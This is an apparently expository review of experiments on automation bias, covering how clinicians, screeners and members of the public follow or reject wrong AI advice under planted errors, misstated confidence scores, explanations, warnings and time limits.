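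The overseer also seldom learns how an alert turned out. A patient whose alert she dismissed may deteriorate on another ward the next day, and a patient the doctors treated may recover whether or not the alert was right. If she has only seconds, she checks fewer alerts and so finds fewer wrong ones. Dolin and colleagues warn that by the time clinicians detect a decline, patients may already have suffered significant harm.

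Usage logs don't make up for this. If staff go on acting on 60% of true alerts and 30% of false ones, the fall in the base rate from 3% to 1% raises the share of alerts they dismiss from 65% to only 68%. If one person stops checking the AI's outputs, the change can be equally hard to see in the total. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control charts to AI software that outlines organs for radiotherapy. Across the department, the charts showed one shift, in the outlines of the upper-arm bone, and no other sign of automation bias or dataset shift. The paper suggests tracking each user separately to catch such changes.

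## Experiments with wrong advice and misstated confidence

Usage logs rarely show whether the system was right, but researchers running an experiment can choose which cases come with wrong advice and then score every decision.

### How a planted-error experiment works

The researcher collects cases whose correct answers she knows from biopsies, years of follow-up or an expert panel. She attaches advice to each case and makes some of it wrong without telling the overseers which. Two quantities describe the result:

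Benefit of right advice = P(correct | right advice) − P(correct | no advice)

Harm of wrong advice = P(correct | no advice) − P(correct | wrong advice)

Measuring the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice requires unaided decisions on the same or comparable cases. Researchers can collect these in a separate session, from other people chosen at random, or by asking for a first answer before the advice appears. Some experiments skip this step and only compare right advice with wrong advice. If the two sets of cases are equally difficult, the difference in results is the benefit plus the harm, and researchers cannot separate the two.

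### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which may have taught the radiologists to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

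| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct output would see little advantage from experience. But the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is therefore the benefit of correct suggestions plus the harm of wrong ones. If these radiologists would have graded half of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, about 30 points of the gap would be harm.

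In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers used the product's own errors rather than planting any, choosing cases that included 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it had raised a false alarm.

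For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (ten cancers) to 39% with the AI (between five and six). For the AI's false alarms, however, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers did better with the wrong advice than without it.

One explanation is the way the product displays its output. It marks any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, and the study counted such marks on normal mammograms as false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, shows a normal mammogram with marks scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it for recall when they read alone, but only two did with the AI. A score of 35% may have reassured readers who were already worried.

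Alternatively, the readers may have become stricter about recalling anyone. In both sets of cases they recalled fewer women the second time, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Every reader worked unaided first, so the effect of the AI cannot be distinguished from that of a second session. Still, the fall in sensitivity is large and resembles the drop from 46% to 21% that Alberdi and colleagues found on unmarked cancers with an older tool and separate groups of readers.

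Eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 0.47 unaided. That 6% drop seems too small to explain why they found only slightly more than half as many of these cancers as they did unaided. They probably looked at many of the cancers but judged them differently. Fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. This change was in the false-alarm cases according to Taib and colleagues' abstract, but in the missed cancers according to AuntMinnie.

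The researchers recommend that vendors set thresholds to reduce missed cancers, since readers may be able to dismiss false alarms, but they also recommend against adding more marks. These aims conflict because a lower threshold produces more marks. Median reading time was 34 seconds for cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds for cases with none.

### Clinicians advised by language models

Wrong AI advice can mislead even clinicians who have had AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six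 recommendations.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the flawed recommendations affected only those participants, their loss would be nearer 40 points per altered case.

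This trial had no unaided group either, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which suggests that people follow wrong advice even without severe time pressure.

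Nurses made similar mistakes even when they learned the correct answer after each case. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each one. The recommendation was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680).

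In signal detection terms, these rates imply a d′ of about 1.0, meaning participants could partly tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and a c of −0.49, meaning they leaned towards accepting. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true tendency to accept may have been slightly stronger. The panel company did not verify professional licences, and accepting a recommendation on a web page is easier than giving a patient a drug.

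### Specialists who ignored good advice

Other experiments found mostly the opposite problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper (2025) reports on 223 German dermatologists who judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The AI was wrong on five randomly chosen lesions, and participants knew it was about 80% accurate.

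| First answer | AI | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

Dermatologists corrected only 10% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and abandoned 14% of their right first answers when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, but would have reached 79% if they had simply copied the AI. They kept 1,245 wrong answers despite correct advice, far more than the 82 right answers they gave up after wrong advice.

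Measured by how far their answers moved, the dermatologists relied slightly more on correct advice than on wrong advice, so the 14% does not prove that they found wrong advice more persuasive. An answer counted as correct only if it was at least 61 for a malignant lesion or at most 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion after wrong advice therefore lost a correct answer through a small adjustment, while correcting an error often took a larger one.

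*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments with over 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. They gave a diagnosis before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was usually about 80% accurate. Their pooled accuracy then rose by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the paper's abstract gives 2. Gains in individual experiments ranged from about 1 point for knee scans to 9 for spinal X-rays, where the AI was less accurate than the average participant.

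When the AI disagreed with them, participants adopted its answer only 28% of the time. They usually kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong, but more often than not they also kept a wrong answer when the advice was right. The paper concludes that disuse, or rejecting correct advice, is more common and more consequential than following wrong advice.

It also reports a rate of "appropriate reliance" of only 28%, which sounds worse than it is. When the participant and the AI are both right, the measure counts the case as appropriate only if the participant's confidence rises, so a radiologist who was already correct and fully confident cannot be counted as relying appropriately.

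Disuse can also waste a capable system. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

Overseers in these experiments may have followed wrong advice less often partly because they were asked for an answer first, and people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before giving a reading. When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct reading to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (34%).

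In Milan, a first reading gave little protection, although the researchers recommend one as a safeguard. The size of the disagreement with the AI may matter more. A radiologist can move by one category without feeling that she has reversed her diagnosis, but a dermatologist whose AI calls a benign lesion malignant has to reject one of the two answers.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Own answer before advice | Result |
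|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | No | 20–46% correct with wrong advice, 80–82% with right advice |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Six weeks earlier | Sensitivity on missed cancers fell from 71% to 39% |
| Trial of 44 physicians | 3 of 6 in one group | Not required | 73.3% with flawed advice, 84.9% with error-free advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | No | Accepted 50% of wrong advice |
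| Pesapane and colleagues | 60 of 200 | In half of altered cases | Followed wrong advice in 34–36% of altered cases |
| Küper | 5 of 24 | Yes | Wrong advice overturned 14% of correct answers |

The percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would not give a valid general rate of automation bias. In Milan, for example, the denominator for the 34% includes altered cases that the radiologist had already misread. The rate must have been higher among the altered cases she had read correctly.

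### Explanations and heatmaps

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* lists several safeguards that Dratsch's team proposed after their experiment, including showing how confident the system is, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. An explanation could help by showing that a recommendation rests on something irrelevant, but it could also make a wrong recommendation look better supported.

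Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations with a deliberately biased model. According to The Hospitalist, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

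Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the clinicians' unaided baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explanations did not prevent this loss of accuracy. If clinicians responded the same way to a mix of predictions from both models, the gain would disappear once about 28% of predictions came from the biased model (4.4 / 15.7).

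Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model, worked much better in Milan. When radiologists saw them beside the recommendation, they followed wrong advice in 18% of altered cases, down from 36%, if the AI's advice came first, and in 17%, down from 34%, if they read the image first. The least experienced readers improved most, from 42% to 20% when the AI's advice came first.

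However, the study's design may have made the heatmaps look more effective than they were. Readers worked first unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, so by the last session they had seen the mammograms twice and may have learned to distrust the AI. The researchers also planted errors by altering the AI's recommendations. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, some heatmaps would have contradicted the altered recommendations and exposed the errors. When a model makes a genuine error, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may look consistent with the recommendation.

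A heatmap may also make no clear difference to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

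### Warnings about particular cases

Unlike an explanation, which supports the system's answer, a warning tells the overseer that the answer may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), researchers in Pakistan, describe a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families, and it appeared with a red-to-green traffic light.

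The physicians with this help scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the trial cannot show which component was responsible, and the interval includes gains too small to matter much.

The word "nudge" also understates what the traffic light did, because it gave physicians new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong. Its value depends on whether the other models can detect the first model's errors. They may detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own, because models trained on similar data may err on the same cases. A hospital should therefore test such a warning on the system's own errors before relying on it.

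Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to time the help to the overseer's level of trust. Doctors diagnosed 30 cases each, with help from a simulated AI that was 71% accurate, and rated their trust in it after every case. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and differed from their own, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

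The researchers then showed arguments against the AI's answer when trust was high, and arguments for it when trust was low. Across this task and a set of science questions for the general public, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. But the researchers could not reliably infer trust from people's behavior, so the method needs people to rate their trust after each case. A nurse answering alerts has little time for ratings or pauses.

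### Accurate probabilities and people's decisions

Showing a confidence score is an easier safeguard to provide, but it helps only if people use the score. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to make decisions using a model's predictions. In one task, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. Each person worked through 20 cases, learned the real outcome after each, and rated their trust in the model.

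Calibration reduced the scores' expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's actions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and their trust did not change significantly.

Calibration is still useful, because a person who responds to 70% in the same way whether or not it is accurate will make better decisions when it is accurate. The experiment measured how closely people's actions tracked the scores, and did not establish whether calibration improved their decisions. It does show that an auditor cannot expect overseers to notice when a vendor has corrected the scores.

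Nizri and colleagues then changed the scores to fit how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a model of choice under risk by Kahneman and Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. They passed each calibrated probability through an approximate inverse of this formula before displaying it, so that people would perceive roughly the calibrated value. A calibrated 10% would appear as about 4.5%. In both tasks, people's actions tracked the predictions more closely than with calibration alone, but their reported trust still did not change.

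This correction would be risky for alerts. If a hospital tells staff to act at 10% and the screen shows a 10% risk as 4.5%, a nurse following the rule would ignore that patient. The participants also had no such rule and little at stake. In a hospital, a clear threshold for action is probably a better remedy for distorted perception of risk than changing the number on the screen.

### Learning to correct a misstated score

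If a system always overstates its confidence, experienced overseers might learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who each made 50 judgements. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour an AI had identified as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence score could help. After each judgement, participants learned whether they were correct.

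The AI was always right half of the time, but the meaning of its confidence differed between four groups:

| AI's confidence | Best cut-off for believing it | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw overconfident scores believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. They had learned to use a stricter cut-off, though nobody had told them that the AI was overconfident.

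Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that resembles the calibration regression described earlier. If c is the stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

The intercept b represents general trust in the AI, and the slope w represents how much weight the person gives to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The change in w is also proportional to ln(c / (1 − c)), so for the same error, w changes more after an extreme score than after a score near 50%.

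On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a stated 90% as an 89% chance that the AI was right. If the AI is then wrong and the learning rate is 0.1 for both terms, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and participants would treat the next stated 90% as 83%. After several such errors, they would discount the score heavily.

Participants failed to learn much more often when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% did not get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the confidence score (a slope near zero), while those who succeeded treated higher confidence as a sign that the AI was more likely to be wrong (a negative slope).

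Few vendors would sell a system whose scores were all reversed, but the scores can be reversed for some cases, as they were for the patients who worried the nurse in the earlier example. She would have to learn to reverse the score for those patients only, which is harder than the task that 44% of these participants failed.

Real overseers also get far less feedback. A San Diego nurse would need two and a half years to see 50 alerts, and she would seldom learn which were true. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues' nurses received it after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. These nurses had to judge a different medical question each time, whereas in the dots experiment one number contained all the useful information.

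So a hospital should not count on experience to teach staff to correct for an overconfident system. It could give them a training session on stored cases with known outcomes, where they would review years' worth of alerts in an hour. But the training would go out of date whenever someone recalibrated the model.

### How far the results carry over

The researcher chooses the share of wrong advice, and that choice can determine whether the AI appears to help or harm. In Küper's data, right advice raised dermatologists' accuracy by 3.1 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1. With 21% of the advice wrong, accuracy rose by 1 point overall. If the dermatologists responded the same way with 5% wrong, they would gain 2.6 points, and with 50% wrong they would lose 2.0. An auditor should therefore weight an experiment's separate effects of right and wrong advice by how often the audited system is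 right and wrong.

Even this assumes that people respond to each error the same way when errors are rare, and they may not. Frequent errors give participants reason to be suspicious, so experiments with 30% or 50% wrong advice may understate how readily people follow a system that is nearly always right. In Choudhury's experiment, though, more than half of the advice was wrong, and reported trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session.

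Cancer was also unusually common in the test mammograms. Two-thirds of Taib's and half of those in Milan showed it, compared with 6 in 1,000 in the German screening programme. Readers who expect cancer in half of all cases presumably search harder than those who have just seen 200 normal mammograms in a row. If so, unflagged cancers would be even easier to miss in practice, although screening programmes often have a second reader who may catch them.

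Planted errors may differ from genuine ones in ways that affect the results. The AI in Küper's study was wrong on random lesions, including easy ones where a dermatologist could see the mistake. Real systems tend to fail on difficult cases, where the overseer is less able to correct them. Wrong advice also does less harm on those cases, because the overseer would more often have been wrong without it. Experiments with random errors can therefore overestimate both the accuracy of final decisions and the harm from wrong advice. Taib avoided this problem by choosing errors that a commercial product had made.

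Small numbers of participants make some results much less precise than they appear. The 36% in Milan comes from 180 judgements, which would give a margin of error of 7 percentage points if they were independent. But six radiologists made 30 judgements each, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person would double the margin to 14 points. The study's comparisons by experience have only two radiologists per group. More images would not solve this, because six radiologists are too few to show how much radiologists differ from one another.

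Nobody's health depended on these decisions. Participants might have checked less carefully than they would with a real patient, or more carefully because they knew they were being studied. They also couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which can expose a wrong recommendation. A hospital could hide the test, as airports do when they insert images of bombs into baggage X-rays. It could add stored mammograms to a radiologist's normal list with the AI's original errors attached, provided that it removed them before anyone contacted a patient. It could not ethically hide a real patient's alert to see whether the nurse would notice.

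## Experiments with time limits

People follow wrong advice even when they have plenty of time. To find out whether a time limit makes this more common, researchers give people the same task with more time and with less. Some found that people in a hurry relied on the system more, some found that they relied on it less, and some found no change. The result seems to depend largely on whether the advice is on the screen from the start or appears after the overseer has formed a view.

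### Ten seconds per image

In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the 28 pathology experts judged half of their 20 images under a ten-second countdown, both when they worked alone and when they saw the AI's estimate. According to Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a standard model of typing and mouse movements gave a limit of seven seconds, but volunteers in a pilot found that too short, so the researchers used the fastest volunteer's average time. The software blurred the image and the AI's output after seven and a half seconds, though participants could still enter an answer afterwards.

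| | No limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Reliance in those 19 cases | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The last row comes from an earlier analysis by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*.

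The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. Neither part of that conclusion is well established. The errors in the overturned cases varied widely, and there were only 19 cases on each side, so the 95% interval for the 8-point increase runs from about −4 to 21. The equal counts are also compatible with the time limit raising or lowering the 7% rate by about 4 points. The increase in reliance is better established (p = 0.017). In a separate regression, the weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

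Rosbach and colleagues' 2024 analysis concluded that a time limit weakened confirmation bias, which here means accepting wrong advice because it repeats one's own mistake. The researchers had expected the limit to strengthen it. For every point between the AI's estimate and the expert's first one, the final answer was 0.65 points from the AI's without a limit and 0.56 points with one. However, experts with no confirmation bias would produce the same figures if they always gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.35 without a limit and 0.44 with one. The drop may therefore reflect the same general increase in reliance on the AI. The researchers ran a second test that separates the two explanations, but only on timed and untimed cases together.

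### Advice on the screen from the start

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect. Members of the public played doctors to sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. The timers showed the minutes remaining and a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which participants could exceed.

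| Assistance | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

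(A second-best medicine earned half a point. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.)

When people saw the AI's advice first, time limits raised overreliance by 18 points but lowered scores by only 3, compared with 15 for people without AI. The AI alone would have scored 70%, so its lead over an unaided person grew from 4 points to 19. Following it more often was therefore partly a sensible response to having less time. An auditor who only counts how often people followed wrong recommendations would treat that response purely as a fault.

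An earlier version of the experiment, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and overreliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. Participants who had worked with timers kept working faster after the timers were gone. An auditor who tests the same staff with and without a time limit may therefore underestimate its effect. The pathologists also worked under both conditions, so the same problem could have hidden part of the effect in their study.

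*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) offers a reason why advice shown first has more influence when time is short. It treats the AI's answer as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust. Adjusting takes time, so people in a hurry stop nearer to the anchor. In the experiments, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, predicted students' performance with an AI's help under different time limits. According to Swaroop and colleagues, more time let people decide in line with their own knowledge instead of accepting the AI's answer.

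The same loss appears when the overseer only has to accept or reject. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice. With 12 seconds instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload.

### Searching bags and medical images

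In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. Some people had no aid, and others had either a highly reliable aid or an unreliable one. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the person's inspection, and the shorter limit lowered performance with or without an aid. In another, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit lowered performance only for people without an aid.

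Later papers cite this work for findings that seem to conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite it for reduced reliance under time pressure, whereas Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe participants who agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both can be true, since people may agree with many wrong recommendations and still follow the aid less often when hurried. But performance alone cannot show whether reliance rose or fell, because people can do worse by following the aid too much or too little.

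In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, the same two researchers had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image and tracked the search through mouse movements. Time pressure made unaided people worse at telling images with a target from those without one, but it didn't have this effect on people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less when they had less time and when they had the aid. People using the aid did worse than the aid alone at every time limit.

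The last result does not by itself show that the time limit was at fault, because a very reliable aid leaves little room for improvement at any speed. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time and a person corrects half of its errors. The team is more accurate than the aid alone only if the person wrongly overrides fewer than one in 38 of the aid's correct outputs. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, the person could wrongly override about one in five and still break even. An auditor should therefore compare the team with both the unaided person and the aid alone before blaming the time limit.

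Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* that time pressure increased the risk of missing critical items even with automated support.

### Advice after a first judgement

A time limit can reduce the time an overseer has to form her own view or the time she has to weigh the AI's advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately in spatial reasoning and counting tasks. Participants followed the AI's suggestion less often when they had less time to weigh it. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. People generally stuck to their first answers, which fits the anchoring account if the anchor is the person's own judgement.

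In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In the timed condition, they earned a 50-cent bonus only for correct decisions made within 30 seconds. The AI was right on half of the reviews. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a justification written by ChatGPT.

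With either kind of explanation, the time limit led people to correct fewer of their own mistakes after right advice and abandon more correct answers after wrong advice, although only the declines in performance with ChatGPT's justifications were clearly significant. This pattern is what we would expect if people checked less. Haduong and Smith instead say that participants relied more on the AI, and one participant reported simply going along with it. But if most people had done so, they would have corrected more of their mistakes. Most likely, some copied the AI in a hurry and others ignored it.

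The military experiments found no increase in reliance. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds per scenario. Participants saw the AI's recommendation after reviewing the details. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% where it was clearly wrong and 60% where it would help allies but might harm civilians. Only the type of scenario had a reported effect on these rates. This is weak evidence about reliance, because the effects of wrong advice to attack and wrong advice to hold fire could cancel out in the totals.

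*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a very similar task with cadets and officers, gives a more direct test because some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants made wrong choices more often when the AI recommended them than when they had no AI, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Time pressure did affect how participants felt about their decisions. In the experiment by Salatino and colleagues, average felt responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, was 69 with the AI and 75 without it. It was 71 with the 4-second limit and 73 with 15 seconds.

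### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Time allowed | When the advice appeared | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or no limit | With the image | More reliance |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60 seconds recommended or no timer | With the puzzle | Overreliance up 18 points |
| Swaroop and colleagues | As above, plus 20 seconds to reconsider | After a first answer | Overreliance up 8 points, possibly by chance |
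| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Before inspection | Worse performance with or without an aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | After inspection | Worse performance only without an aid |
| Cao and colleagues | Varied separately for each stage | After a first answer | Less following when there was less time to weigh the advice |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds or no limit | After a first answer | Worse use of right and wrong advice when explained |
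| Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 seconds | After reviewing the scenario | No reported change in attacks |

The explanation that best fits these results is the order in which overseers see the advice and form their own judgement. If the advice is there from the start, it is the most readily available answer when time runs out. An overseer who has already formed a view can fall back on her own answer instead, and a shorter limit gives her less time to be persuaded to change it.

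The evidence for this is still thin. In the alien puzzles, timers raised overreliance by 10 points more when advice came first than when people answered first, but the 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the reported standard errors, is about −7 to 27 points. Rieger and Manzey compared the two orders in separate experiments, and the remaining studies differ in much more than the order.

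How easily people can check the AI's advice probably matters as well. Participants could verify a recommendation in the alien puzzles, but this took effort, which the timer discouraged. In the drone task, an officer could see in four seconds that some of the AI's suggestions were absurd. People judging hotel reviews on their own are right only about 55% of the time, so they can't check the advice properly even with unlimited time.

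System reliability only partly explains the effect of time limits. A reliable aid protected people from time pressure in the medical search, but in the luggage experiment where advice came first, the shorter limit did harm at both levels of reliability. Reliability matters more for judging whether a rise in reliance is good or bad. Relying more on an aid that is right 95% of the time usually improves decisions, but relying more on the hotel-review AI, which was right half of the time, would not.

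The length of the limit does not predict whether it has an effect either. A four-second limit left the officers' attack rates unchanged, while an unenforced 60-second limit had a large effect on the puzzle solvers. Haduong and Smith's participants also hurried more than they had to, averaging 20 seconds when they had 30 and about 30 when they were not timed. An auditor should therefore record how long people actually take, because they may use much less time than they are allowed.

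Expertise reduces reliance, but nobody has shown that it weakens the effect of a time limit. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, lowered reliance by 0.06, and the countdown raised it by the same amount. The estimate for experience pools timed and untimed cases, so experienced pathologists may have reacted to the countdown as strongly as less experienced ones.

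*Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless describes the evidence that time pressure increases reliance as robust, and uses this effect to validate a new measure of reliance. The measure passes if 20 people given one hour for a programming task score higher than 20 people given four hours. It may be fair to assume that time pressure increases reliance among programmers who can hand over whole pieces of work. But a nurse with ten seconds to weigh an alert might rely on it less than a nurse with more time would, and the test would then reject a valid measure.

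### What safeguards cost in time

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice adds little time unless they are in a hurry. In the alien puzzles, it added 3 seconds per case without timers and 14 seconds with them. At those speeds, someone under time pressure would finish 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if the advice came first, but only 22 if they had to answer first. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a clinical imaging study by Fogliato and colleagues, without explicit time pressure, in which the order made no difference to the time taken.

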